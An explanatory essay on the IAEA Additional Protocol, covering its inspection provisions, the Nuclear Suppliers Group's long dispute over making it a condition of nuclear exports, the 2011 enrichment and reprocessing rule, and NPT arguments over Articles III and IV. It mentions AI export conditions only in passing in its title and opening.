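# The IAEA Additional Protocol as a condition of nuclear trade, and similar conditions on access to AI

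## What the Additional Protocol adds to ordinary nuclear inspection

The Additional Protocol is an agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civil nuclear programmes stay civil. It requires the state to declare more to the Agency and lets inspectors visit more places. No state has to sign one, but since the early 2000s some governments that sell uranium, reactors or nuclear technology have tried to make it a condition of the sale. Some buyers, most notably Brazil, have refused. Governments now also attach conditions to the export of advanced AI chips, and some proposals would give countries access to AI in exchange for accepting inspections.

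### The bargain behind it

The Protocol builds on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which agreed to negotiate on disarmament. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and must, under Article III, accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, so that outsiders can check that it keeps this promise. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises an exchange of equipment and knowledge. Members have argued for decades about whether a supplier may ask for more than Article III requires without infringing Article IV.

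### What ordinary inspectors may see

A state meets its Article III duty by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement. These agreements follow an IAEA model from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153, whose text is in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and the IAEA has the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards are applied to all of that material.

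Ordinary inspection resembles an audit. The plant's operator records every batch of uranium, plutonium or thorium that enters or leaves. Inspectors check those records against the state's reports, measure and sample the material, and use seals and surveillance to reveal any movement between visits. They then calculate the difference between the recorded and measured stock in each accounting zone, with a margin of error. The aim is to detect in good time any diversion of enough material to matter for a bomb.

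Routine inspections check only the nuclear material a state has declared, and inspectors may enter only the "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have agreed for each plant. The model safeguards agreement also limits routine inspection of a reactor to 50 inspector-days a year. Most plants get a week's notice, but those that hold plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5% in uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction), get 24 hours. The IAEA may make some visits unannounced. Routine inspections don't cover uranium mines and ore mills, though states must report certain exports and imports of what they produce. They also don't cover buildings that hold no nuclear material, regardless of what is made there.

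Iraq had an agreement of this kind. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA learned that Iraq had built nuclear facilities without declaring them. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024) treats this discovery as the origin of the reform. Inspectors had regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, but some of the secret work had gone on there in buildings they did not inspect.

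The agreement already gave the IAEA authority over all nuclear material, declared or not, but inspectors lacked a practical way to look for anything missing from a state's declaration. A 2024 resolution of the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, notes that inspectors should verify both the correctness and the completeness of the declaration.

Even without the Additional Protocol, if the IAEA considers a state's information inadequate, it can use a special inspection to seek further information or access to places beyond the agreed points. But it must first consult the state, and any additional access comes "in agreement with the State". If the two disagree, the question goes to arbitration or to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member governments that oversees its work. The Board can call on the state to act without delay only if it decides that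 a step is essential and urgent. In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, where it suspected undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA has almost never used special inspections, probably because asking for one amounts to a public accusation.

### The Model Protocol, provision by provision

After its experiences in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2. Part of the reform needed new legal authority, so a committee of the IAEA's Board, Committee 24, negotiated the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) in 1996 and 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) sets out the major issues in the negotiation. The Board approved the Model Protocol in 1997. A state with a comprehensive safeguards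 agreement that wants a Protocol must accept all the measures in the model.

Most of the new information comes through a wider declaration. The state must describe any research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorises or controls, even if the research uses no nuclear material. It must send a map of each nuclear site and describe every building there, including the canteen. It must also give the location and capacity of its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years, and the scale of work at each place that carries out a listed manufacturing activity, such as making centrifuge parts or building hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material). For private research on enrichment, or on reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to find out and tell the Agency.

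The state must also report its exports of listed nuclear equipment each quarter, with the quantity and destination. If the IAEA asks, an importing state that also has a Protocol must confirm what the exporter reported. Any mismatch between the two governments' accounts gives inspectors something to investigate. The first general declaration is due 180 days after the Protocol enters into force, and updates are due by 15 May each year.

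The new visits are called complementary access, and the rules depend on the place. Inspectors may visit a nuclear site, a declared mine or a decommissioned plant on a selective basis, without a particular suspicion, to assure themselves that nothing undeclared is going on. They may visit a declared laboratory or workshop away from a nuclear site only to resolve a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it. The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site for another inspection and want to see another building there, the minimum is two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances.

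Inspectors may also take environmental samples of air, water, soil or vegetation, or wipe a smear from a surface. Enrichment and reprocessing shed tiny particles that are hard to clean away, and laboratory analysis can show what sort of work produced them. The Protocol ordinarily allows sampling at a single location, but the Board must first approve the method for sampling a wide area to search for a hidden plant.

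The state can ask for managed access, meaning arrangements that keep certain things out of the inspectors' sight. It may do so to stop knowledge useful for weapons from spreading, to meet safety or security rules, or to protect commercial secrets. For example, it might cover a machine or agree on a fixed route through a hall. The arrangements must still let the inspectors do what is needed to give "credible assurance" that the place hides no nuclear material or activity.

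The Additional Protocol's inspection powers are much narrower than the common description of them as inspection anywhere, at any time. The IAEA may not seek to verify the declaration "mechanistically or systematically". It must request access in writing and give its reasons, and it must normally let the state explain a discrepancy first. Visits take place in working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and its officials may accompany the inspectors. A state may reject any individual inspector. If a state is "unable" to give access to a workshop or laboratory away from a nuclear site, it may try to satisfy the Agency by other means. One clause covers any location the IAEA names, but inspectors may at first only take environmental samples there, and if the state cannot let them in, they may have to take the samples at an adjacent location.

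### A workshop with no uranium

Suppose a firm makes rotor tubes, the thin cylinders that spin inside the gas centrifuges now used by most countries that enrich uranium. No uranium has ever entered the building.

Under a comprehensive agreement alone, the workshop is outside routine inspection because it holds no nuclear material. The state keeps no nuclear accounts for it and does not report it, and inspectors have no strategic point there. If an IAEA analyst suspects that the tubes are going to a secret plant, the agency can ask the state about it, but the state may say little. The next step is a special inspection, which requires consultations and the state's agreement. Otherwise, inspectors see the tubes only once they are spinning in a plant that the state has declared.

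Within 180 days of the Protocol taking effect, the state must tell the IAEA where the rotor-tube workshop is and how much it makes, because the workshop is on the list of manufacturing activities. To use invented figures, the workshop might make 3,000 tubes a year while the country's one declared enrichment plant has installed 1,000 new machines. The IAEA may then ask where the other 2,000 tubes went. Perhaps many broke in testing, or the firm is building up a stock. If it exported them, the quarterly reports should show it. If the answer does not settle the matter, inspectors can visit with a day's notice. They may look around, take wipe samples from surfaces, use radiation detectors and read the production and shipping records. The state may ask to screen off the machines that shape the tubes, provided the inspectors can still work out how many tubes left the building. If the workshop is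 on the site of the enrichment plant, inspectors can visit without first finding a discrepancy, and two hours' notice may be enough.

The Protocol helps less against a state that intends to cheat, which would leave the workshop off the list. The IAEA could ask to take samples there, but only if it had heard of the building, through another country's export reports, satellite pictures or the like. A workshop that has never held uranium would give clean samples, and inspectors may look around only if the samples fail to resolve the question. Inspectors with a Protocol are therefore much better placed to spot an inconsistency than to find a well-kept secret, though a state that has to keep several declarations consistent year after year has more chances to make a mistake.

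### The broader conclusion

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every state it inspects. If a state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, the Agency will conclude at most that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state has both, the Agency may draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The Agency's reason for requiring both, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, is that only the two instruments together give it enough information and access to credibly rule out undeclared work. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reports that some non-nuclear-weapon states consider comprehensive safeguards sufficient and the Protocol an unnecessary burden.

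A state with a Protocol does not automatically receive the broader conclusion. Of the 137 states with both instruments in 2024, 75 received it, while the Agency was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed in 61, according to Nuclear Engineering International. One of the 75 was Morocco, which received it for the first time. Its Protocol had been in force since April 2011, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), so the wait was about thirteen years. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the 2025 figures as 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. A state can also miss out through no fault of its own. The IAEA again could not draw the conclusion for Ukraine, because the war keeps it from verifying some declared material. A supplier that insists on the Protocol therefore gets only the possibility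 of this assurance, often some time later.

The broader conclusion affects how the Agency plans its visits to a state. IAEA analysts identify the technically possible routes by which the state could get bomb material and estimate whether each would take up to two years, two to five years, or five or more. The Agency puts the most effort into short routes and the most sensitive material. To cover steps the state might take in secret, it relies particularly on complementary access, and also on analysis at headquarters. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), by mid-2025 the Agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states with the broader conclusion. The expected number of yearly field visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them. This weakens the complaint about burden, at least for states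 with the broader conclusion, though the number of visits does not reflect the cost of preparing the declarations.

### Who has a Protocol and who does not

On 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 138 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, up from 137 at the end of 2024. Six states with other kinds of safeguards agreement also had a Protocol in force, for a total of 144. The total was still 144 at the end of 2025, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and twelve more states had signed a Protocol but not brought it into force. The European Union reports that Guinea and Somalia brought both agreements into force in the first half of 2026. If no other state has done so since, 140 states now have both and 146 have a Protocol.

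The number of states with an Additional Protocol in force slightly overstates the Protocol's reach, because it includes the five nuclear-weapon states and India, whose Protocols differ a good deal from the model. The Russian and Chinese versions give inspectors no physical access to any facility, and the American one excludes activities of direct national security significance. India, which never joined the NPT, reports only on its nuclear-related exports and grants no complementary access. States with very different obligations can therefore satisfy a supply contract that requires an Additional Protocol in force.

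In mid-2025 there were 47 states with a safeguards agreement and no Protocol. Many have little or no nuclear material. The holdouts that matter for trade are few, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies listed eight with significant nuclear activities that had not begun negotiating as of October 2024:

- Argentina and Brazil, which have a joint inspection agency of their own
- Egypt, which refuses further commitments until Israel joins the NPT or the Middle East becomes a zone free of nuclear weapons
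- Syria, Venezuela and North Korea
- Israel and Pakistan, both outside the NPT

Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 and never brought it into force, but applied it provisionally, as the model text allows, from January 2016 until February 2021. Algeria and Belarus have signed it but not brought it into force. Saudi Arabia, which wants nuclear power plants, has not signed.

### Who can make it a condition

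A condition of supply is a requirement that the buyer's government must meet before a supplier will export. A single supplier can impose one through its own law or policy, or through the cooperation agreement it signs with the buyer. This is the quickest way to impose one, but the buyer may find another seller.

A treaty can also require the Additional Protocol. The NPT forbids its members to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material involved, but it does not mention the Protocol, which came almost thirty years later. In the 2006 treaty that made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone, five Central Asian states agreed not to supply nuclear material or equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless it has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a Protocol. The pledge carries some weight because one of the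 five, Kazakhstan, mines more uranium than any other country. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons requires less. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a non-nuclear-armed member that already had a Protocol when the treaty took effect in January 2021 must keep it or something at least as strong, and the others need only a comprehensive agreement.

The third possibility is a group of suppliers acting together. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 exporting governments that set common guidelines, could make the condition hard to avoid, because a buyer refused by one member could not turn to another. But the group decides by consensus, so any one member can block a rule.

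## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the rule it could not agree

Nuclear exporters began to agree on common conditions before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed. The NPT restricts exports of equipment "especially designed" for nuclear work but does not define that phrase, so fifteen governments began meeting in Vienna in 1971 to decide what it covered and on what terms they would sell. They became known as the Zangger Committee, after their Swiss chairman, and in 1974 they published a list of items. Suppliers call it the trigger list because exporting anything on it "triggers" IAEA safeguards, according to the committee's own history in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026).

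Also in 1974, India tested a nuclear device that drew on technology foreign suppliers had provided for civil use. Exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975 (Pretorius, *Nuclear Politics of Denial*, 2013). In January 1978 eight governments, among them the United States, the Soviet Union, France and Japan, sent the group's first guidelines to the Agency (IAEA, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines*, 1978). Under these guidelines a member would sell trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if the material or plant concerned was under IAEA safeguards, so a buyer could still run other nuclear plants without inspection.

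The group closed this gap in 1992. Since then, a non-nuclear-weapon state has needed a comprehensive safeguards agreement before members will sell it anything on the list, according to Matt Bowen (2021), in *Stronger International Safeguards as a Condition of Supply to Nuclear Energy Programs*. The rule required nothing new of most buyers, because Article III already obliged every non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT to have such an agreement. It hurt countries outside the treaty, such as India and Pakistan. A committee of the treaty's 1990 review conference had recommended the rule, and in 1995 the treaty's members endorsed comprehensive safeguards as a "necessary precondition" for new supply.

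The guidelines are not a treaty. They set out what suppliers "should" do, and each government applies them through its own export law.

### Exceptions for safety, old contracts and India

Members wrote two exceptions into the 1992 rule, and both remained in the version the group sent to the Agency in 2016 (IAEA, *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea*, 2016). The first lets a supplier sell, in exceptional cases, to a state without a comprehensive agreement if the export is essential for the safe operation of an existing plant and that plant is under safeguards. Russia used this exception to justify sending fuel to India's Tarapur reactors in 2001.

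The other exception covers agreements and contracts made on or before 3 April 1992. A government that adopted the guidelines later can use its own adoption date instead. When China joined the group in 2004, it reportedly declared that the exception covered two reactors it was supplying to Pakistan's Chashma site. In 2010 it announced two more and said the exception covered them too. Bowen notes that critics saw such uses as undermining the 1992 rule. These cases also show that an exemption for old contracts can be applied broadly if members do not agree at the outset which contracts it covers.

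In 2008 the group made what Bowen describes as, in effect, a third exception. It allowed exports to Indian sites under IAEA safeguards, although India has nuclear weapons and keeps other facilities outside inspection. Members thus agreed to waive a safeguards condition for one large buyer in the same period in which they failed to agree on a new condition for all buyers. They have not agreed to admit India to the group. China has argued that there is no precedent for admitting a state outside the NPT, and the talks produced no consensus in 2025, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026).

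### The push to require the Protocol

In 2004 the world learned that a network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya. That February, in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington, President George W. Bush proposed that "only states that have signed the Additional Protocol" should be able to import equipment for civil nuclear programmes. Requiring only a signature was a weak test, since Iran had already signed.

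Bush also asked the group to refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have full-scale working plants. In return, he said, exporters should ensure that states which renounced these technologies could buy reactor fuel reliably and at a reasonable cost. The ban would have permanently divided the world into countries with the technology and countries without it, and most members rejected it.

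The Protocol proposal had more support but made little progress. At its 2000 plenary, the group encouraged states to conclude a Protocol. In 2005 it publicly acknowledged that members were discussing the Protocol as a condition of supply, and in 2006 it adopted an "approach" to those discussions. Bowen found no decision in the fifteen years that followed. Outsiders know little about the members' discussions in that period. Pretorius points out that the statements after some meetings give little more than the location of the next one, and much of what else is known comes from leaks and interviews.

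Members delayed the general Protocol rule partly because they chose to finish new guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing first, according to Hibbs (2010), in *Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol*. Talks on the guidelines lasted until 2011, and no general rule followed.

Pressure also came from outside the group's meetings. In 2008 a panel of IAEA advisers led by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, recommended that suppliers require the Protocol for all nuclear export licences. In September 2009 UN Security Council resolution 1887 encouraged governments deciding on nuclear exports to consider whether the buyer had signed and ratified a Protocol, but left them free to sell if it had not. Action 37 of the 2010 NPT review conference was weaker still, encouraging members to consider whether the buyer "has brought into force IAEA safeguards obligations" without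 mentioning the Protocol. The NPT's members endorsed the 1992 rule within three years, but they have never given the Protocol a comparable endorsement.

The position was much the same in early 2026. According to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, the guidelines require comprehensive safeguards for trigger-list exports, and members have made the Protocol a condition only for enrichment and reprocessing. The Vienna Group of Ten, which includes Australia, Canada and Sweden, still wants the Protocol to be a condition of all new supply to non-nuclear-weapon states, as does the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a coalition that includes Japan. But at a 2025 preparatory meeting for the NPT review conference, three members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, Brazil, South Africa and Russia, described the Protocol as voluntary. A government can hold that view and still let suppliers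 ask for the Protocol, but none of the three seems close to supporting a general rule.

### Members with something to lose

Most members of the group lack a complete fuel cycle and import nuclear items under the same guidelines as other buyers, so a new condition applies to them too. When Bowen wrote in 2021, Argentina had three power reactors, Brazil had two, and Belarus had one and was building a second. None of these countries had a Protocol in force, though Belarus had signed one.

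A rule that took effect at once would have barred all three countries from importing fuel and equipment for these reactors until they complied, and each of them could veto it. Even a willing government can take years to negotiate and ratify a Protocol. Brazil tied its refusal to the slow pace of nuclear disarmament, and one of its ministers called the Protocol a tool of industrial espionage.

Other members had customers to protect. China has a Protocol and would lose nothing as a buyer, but it sells reactors to Pakistan, which has neither a comprehensive safeguards agreement nor a Protocol. A rule without exemptions would end those sales, which China already defends under the exception for old contracts. Russia supplies Belarus, and Bowen noted that it had also discussed reactors with Egypt, which refuses to sign a Protocol. The commercial cost of the rule would fall mainly on suppliers whose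 customers lack a Protocol, although a common rule is supposed to spread that cost evenly so that no supplier loses a sale to a less scrupulous rival.

South Africa's resistance is harder to explain. The country concluded a Protocol in 2002, and at the 2010 NPT review conference its ambassador, Abdul Minty, called the Protocol "indispensable". Yet within the group, South Africa was a leading opponent of making it compulsory, even for enrichment and reprocessing.

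Pretorius, a South African political scientist who interviewed Minty, attributes this mainly to South Africa's membership of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states formed during the Cold War. South Africa and Belarus were the movement's only members in the suppliers' group. The movement holds that Article IV of the NPT allows no conditions beyond those in the treaty. It also sees a double standard when nuclear-armed states demand more from others while modernising their own arsenals. South Africa could depart from this position only if it could justify doing so to the other members.

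One fellow member was of particular concern. Egypt was in good standing with the IAEA, yet the condition would shut it out.

South Africa also had commercial reasons, though these applied more to restrictions on enrichment than to the Protocol itself. It mines uranium and wanted to keep the option of enriching it at home. In 2007 it declined to join a US-led fuel partnership because its energy minister objected to exporting uranium only to get it back refined.

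### The narrower rule of 2011

Under the 1978 guidelines, members were to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, but the guidelines did not define restraint. After the Khan revelations, members wanted something more definite. The United States held out for Bush's ban for four years before it accepted a list of criteria in 2008. One of the first criteria was that the buyer must have an Additional Protocol, and Argentina, Brazil and South Africa objected.

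By the end of 2008, the other members had found wording to satisfy Argentina and Brazil. The draft required a buyer to have either a Protocol in force or a regional arrangement, approved by the IAEA, "which operates to achieve the same objective". The only two arrangements that fitted were Euratom, the European Union's nuclear agency, and the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), through which the two countries have inspected each other's nuclear facilities since the early 1990s. Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon members already had Protocols, so the alternative mattered only to Argentina and Brazil.

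Hibbs thought this was a bad compromise. In his view, the draft wrongly implied that ABACC, an institution, was equivalent to the Protocol, a set of inspection rights. He urged members either to remove the exception or to put the enrichment guidelines aside and work on the general rule. He saw little urgency in adopting the draft because the G8 governments were already following it in practice. Members instead adopted the narrow rule and never agreed on the general one. This outcome fits his warning, but it does not show that his plan would have worked, because the same governments also opposed the Protocol as a condition for other nuclear trade.

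The exception left South Africa isolated, since it could no longer rely on the opposition of the two larger objectors. In June 2010, Turkey unexpectedly opposed any restriction on nuclear trade beyond those in the NPT. It had already complained about a criterion that let suppliers refuse a sale on grounds of "stability and security", because it feared that suppliers would class it as a Middle Eastern state and refuse to sell to it. The 2016 text omits that phrase and instead lets suppliers consider "any relevant factors" at their discretion.

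South Africa also changed its argument. Minty told Pretorius in May 2011 that his government objected to the exception for Argentina and Brazil, not to the Protocol itself. He thought it hypocritical to demand the Protocol from everyone else while two of the group's members went without it. Members rewrote the passage and adopted it on 24 June 2011 at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. The IAEA circulated the new guidelines a month later in its *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011).

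Under the resulting paragraph 6(c), a supplier should authorise exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology only when the buyer has brought into force a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol "or, pending this, is implementing appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA". These agreements may include "a regional accounting and control arrangement" that the IAEA's Board has approved.

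Unlike the 2008 draft, the final text does not claim that a regional arrangement achieves "the same objective". It also moves the Protocol from the list of criteria that a buyer must meet to a separate paragraph about what suppliers should require. According to a leak, an earlier version would have recognised only regional arrangements that predated a certain year. The final text sets no date, so South Africa could tell the Non-Aligned Movement that other countries might one day qualify in the same way as Argentina and Brazil.

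Members did not agree on what "pending this" meant. The United States took it to mean that the group would keep reviewing whether Argentina and Brazil were moving towards a Protocol. Brazil did not accept that the words obliged it to conclude one. *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, by Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, calls the phrase "an expression of hope" that the two countries would eventually adopt the Protocol or at least its main elements. Their account carries some weight because Goorevich chaired the group's Consultative Group. The paragraph sets no deadline, and more than a decade later neither country had begun negotiations.

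### Who can pass

A buyer must first meet the criteria in paragraph 6(a). It must belong to the NPT and comply with it, not be in serious breach of its safeguards agreement, and follow the group's guidelines. It must also have an agreement with the supplier that includes safeguards "in perpetuity". Under this wording, India, Pakistan and Israel do not qualify because they are not in the NPT, regardless of what the group allowed India to buy in 2008.

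The next test, in 6(c), is about safeguards. A state passes if it has both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol in force. Argentina and Brazil pass because of their regional arrangement, ABACC. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela fail because they have neither a Protocol nor a regional arrangement.

Belarus's Protocol, by contrast, really is pending. Belarus could argue that its ordinary safeguards agreement is enough until it ratifies, because the paragraph speaks of agreements "including" a regional arrangement. This reading is hard to sustain, because the paragraph already demands a comprehensive agreement, and the words about a regional arrangement would then add nothing. Bowen reads those words as requiring such an arrangement, and Jonas and colleagues state that the group did not regard just any comprehensive agreement as sufficient.

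In theory, South Africa and Egypt could set up an inspection agency modeled on ABACC and ask the IAEA's Board to approve it. Jonas and colleagues doubt that suppliers would trust it as much as ABACC. Argentina and Brazil had inspected each other for years without reported problems, and they already had both technologies, so selling them more added little risk. A new agency would have no such record. According to the article, no country had called for one.

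Passing the test may bring a buyer little. Under paragraph 7, a supplier of established enrichment technology should hand over a plant in a form that the buyer cannot copy, and should avoid sharing the design knowledge as far as practicable. In a 2011 analysis that Pretorius cites, Hibbs thought it unlikely that anyone would go on supplying Argentina or Brazil indefinitely without Protocols. So in practice members conceded less to the two countries than the argument over the wording might suggest, but they did set a precedent for letting a regional arrangement stand in for the Protocol.

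### Could the group still agree on a general rule?

Bowen, writing for Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, set out several ways to draft a general rule. The simplest would add a sentence saying that suppliers should export trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it has a Protocol in force. He expected this to face the same objections that had blocked the rule so far, so he looked for softer versions.

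One option is to reuse the 2011 wording for all trigger-list items. Argentina and Brazil would meet the condition through ABACC and could go on buying fuel and equipment. Belarus would not meet it, and could veto the change. Pakistan would not meet it either, so China would have the same reason to object as before. South Africa accepted this wording in 2011, but only for technology that few countries ever import. Extending it to reactors and fuel would stop ordinary purchases by Egypt, and South Africa might well refuse.

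Bowen also expected the complaint that other countries could create regional agencies just to meet the test, and suggested that a small change of wording would prevent this. But South Africa had secured this option in 2011, and removing it would probably revive the dispute.

Members could instead exempt agreements older than the new rule. The effect depends on the cut-off date, for which Bowen offered three possibilities:

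- the day the group adopts the rule
- the day in 1997 when the IAEA's Board approved the Model Protocol
- the date that already applies to comprehensive safeguards, which is 3 April 1992 or the day a government adopted the guidelines, if later

The latest date would protect China's existing contracts with Pakistan and Russia's with Belarus. The 1992 date would do little for Belarus, whose reactors are much newer. Whatever the date, Argentina and Brazil would be protected only until they needed a new contract, so they would have little reason to agree. South Africa could object to a new double standard, since established customers would escape a condition that newcomers had to meet. China's use of the existing exemption for Chashma also suggests that members would argue for years about which sales counted as old, a difficulty Bowen acknowledges.

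A related version would put the Protocol in the same paragraph as comprehensive safeguards, so that the existing exceptions covered both. The safety exception might then allow essential supplies to continue to reactors in Argentina, Brazil and Belarus. But it applies only in exceptional cases, and a government that expects to run a reactor for decades is unlikely to want to depend on it.

Bowen also suggests a deadline, for example 1 January 2025 or 2027, to give governments time to bring a Protocol into force before they lost any trade. The first of those dates has passed without a rule. A deadline would suit Belarus, which has already signed a Protocol. It would also treat all buyers alike, which partly answers South Africa's complaint of 2011, but not the Non-Aligned Movement's view that the Protocol must stay voluntary. More time would not persuade Brazil, which objects to the Protocol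 itself. Pakistan has not begun to negotiate one, so a deadline would only postpone the end of China's sales to it.

Members could combine these ideas. Argentina and Brazil would qualify through ABACC, Belarus would have time to ratify, and China could complete its existing contracts. This version probably has the best chance of consensus, but it would demand almost nothing from the governments approving it. Its demands would fall mostly on newcomers outside the group, such as Saudi Arabia. South Africa and the Non-Aligned Movement originally objected to a similar arrangement. Still, the Protocol would add the most assurance in newcomer countries, and Bowen warns that waiting for a perfect text could mean another fifteen years without any rule.

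In the meantime, the guidelines leave each supplier free to set additional conditions "as a matter of national policy".

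## The dispute over the right to peaceful use at the treaty's review conferences

Buyers that object to such national conditions can do little about them inside the Nuclear Suppliers Group unless they are members. Many take their case to the NPT's review conferences, normally held every five years, where the treaty's 191 parties examine how well members are complying and try to agree on a final document by consensus. Delegates there argue, often in the same speech, about whether the NPT obliges a state to conclude an Additional Protocol, whether a supplier may refuse to sell without one, and whether such a refusal is fair. Several governments answer yes to one of these questions and no to another.

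### Two articles and two readings

Article III obliges a non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement" with the IAEA. The article's second paragraph bans nuclear exports without safeguards, and its third requires that the safeguards comply with Article IV and "avoid hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties".

Article IV protects the "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II", which ban the transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons. All parties also "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

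The Non-Aligned Movement, Egypt and Brazil read these passages as a settled bargain, in which non-nuclear-weapon states gave up nuclear weapons and accepted comprehensive safeguards on an agreed model. In return they kept an inalienable right to peaceful use, and no one may now add conditions to it. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(4) Cooperation with the IAEA* (2023) quotes the movement's position that further safeguards measures "shall not undermine, condition, or in any way negatively affect the rights" of these states. On this view, the Protocol is a voluntary confidence-building measure, and a supplier that insists on it makes it compulsory.

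The United States, the European Union, Japan and Australia hold that a state may claim the right to peaceful use only while it keeps the rest of the treaty, including Article III. They treat the export ban in Article III as a minimum, so a supplier may ask for more. They read the promise to facilitate exchange as a general one, so exporters may choose their customers and no government has to sell a particular reactor to a particular buyer.

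### Does the treaty require the Protocol?

Hardly any government claims outright that Article III requires states to conclude an Additional Protocol. In its annual safeguards resolution, the IAEA's General Conference calls concluding a Protocol "the sovereign decision of any State", and the Protocol becomes a legal obligation only once it is in force. The Protocol's origins also suggest that Article III does not require it, since the IAEA's members would not have had to negotiate a new instrument if the article had already required the same measures.

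Some governments come close to claiming that the treaty already requires the Protocol. At the 2026 conference, Britain wanted the final document to describe the comprehensive agreement and the Protocol together as the verification standard "envisioned under Article 3", according to an unofficial machine transcript published by the United Nations (2026). This view has some merit. Article III refers to "the Agency's safeguards system" without limiting it to the system as it stood in 1968, and the Protocol is now part of that system. The article is also meant to prevent states from diverting nuclear energy to weapons, and the case of Iraq showed that ordinary inspections could miss a secret programme.

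But the objectors are right that the article does not require an additional protocol. It requires each state to negotiate and conclude "an agreement", and the IAEA does not treat a state that has only the comprehensive agreement as being in breach. Some 140 states have also accepted an additional protocol. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, later practice counts as a guide to a treaty's meaning only if it establishes that the parties agree on that meaning, and Brazil, Egypt and Russia keep saying that they don't.

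Their argument that a comprehensive agreement therefore verifies enough is weaker. In 2026 Saudi Arabia and Brazil asked the conference to delete a remark that such agreements give only a "limited level" of assurance about undeclared activities. The final document of the 2000 conference had already used that phrase. Saudi Arabia feared that it would suggest a legal defect in the agreements, and pointed to decades of practice with very few cases of non-compliance. That record can't settle the matter, because inspectors would be unlikely to find the activities in question. "Limited" describes what inspectors can detect. Even if a state has done everything the treaty requires, they may be unable to rule out secret work.

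### May a supplier insist on it?

Even if no state has to sign a Protocol, a supplier might still be free to deal only with states that have signed. The "inalienable right" to peaceful use gives the objectors limited help here. The sentence that contains it begins "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting", so it limits how governments may read the treaty. A supplier that refuses a sale under its own export law is not relying on the treaty, and the buyer may still build its own reactor or find another seller.

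The third paragraph of Article III also poses a problem for the objectors. In 2026 the Arab Group, represented by Egypt, wanted the final document to reflect the whole passage about not hampering development, and South Africa wanted to quote it in full. But the passage covers "the safeguards required by this Article", and the objectors' main point is that Article III does not require the Protocol. The wording therefore doesn't cover their case, though they can appeal to its spirit.

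The proponents' argument about linked promises has a similar weakness. Article IV makes the right to peaceful use depend on Articles I and II and does not mention Article III. Few governments rely on that omission. Argentina's *Comité Principal III*, the country's 2026 statement on peaceful uses, defends the right in line with "non-proliferation obligations" generally, and the Arab Group proposed wording on nuclear transfers "in conformity with" Articles I to IV. But even if the right also depends on Article III, it does not require the Protocol, because a state that has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and complies with it has met Article III.

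The argument that Article III sets a minimum is much better. Its export paragraph forbids sales that don't meet its condition, but doesn't oblige suppliers to sell once the buyer has met it. The parties have also accepted at least once that suppliers may go further. In 1995 they endorsed comprehensive safeguards as a precondition for new supply, although the export paragraph requires safeguards only on the material involved in the sale. That precedent is limited, because the burden fell on states outside the treaty, whereas the Protocol would be a new burden on the parties themselves.

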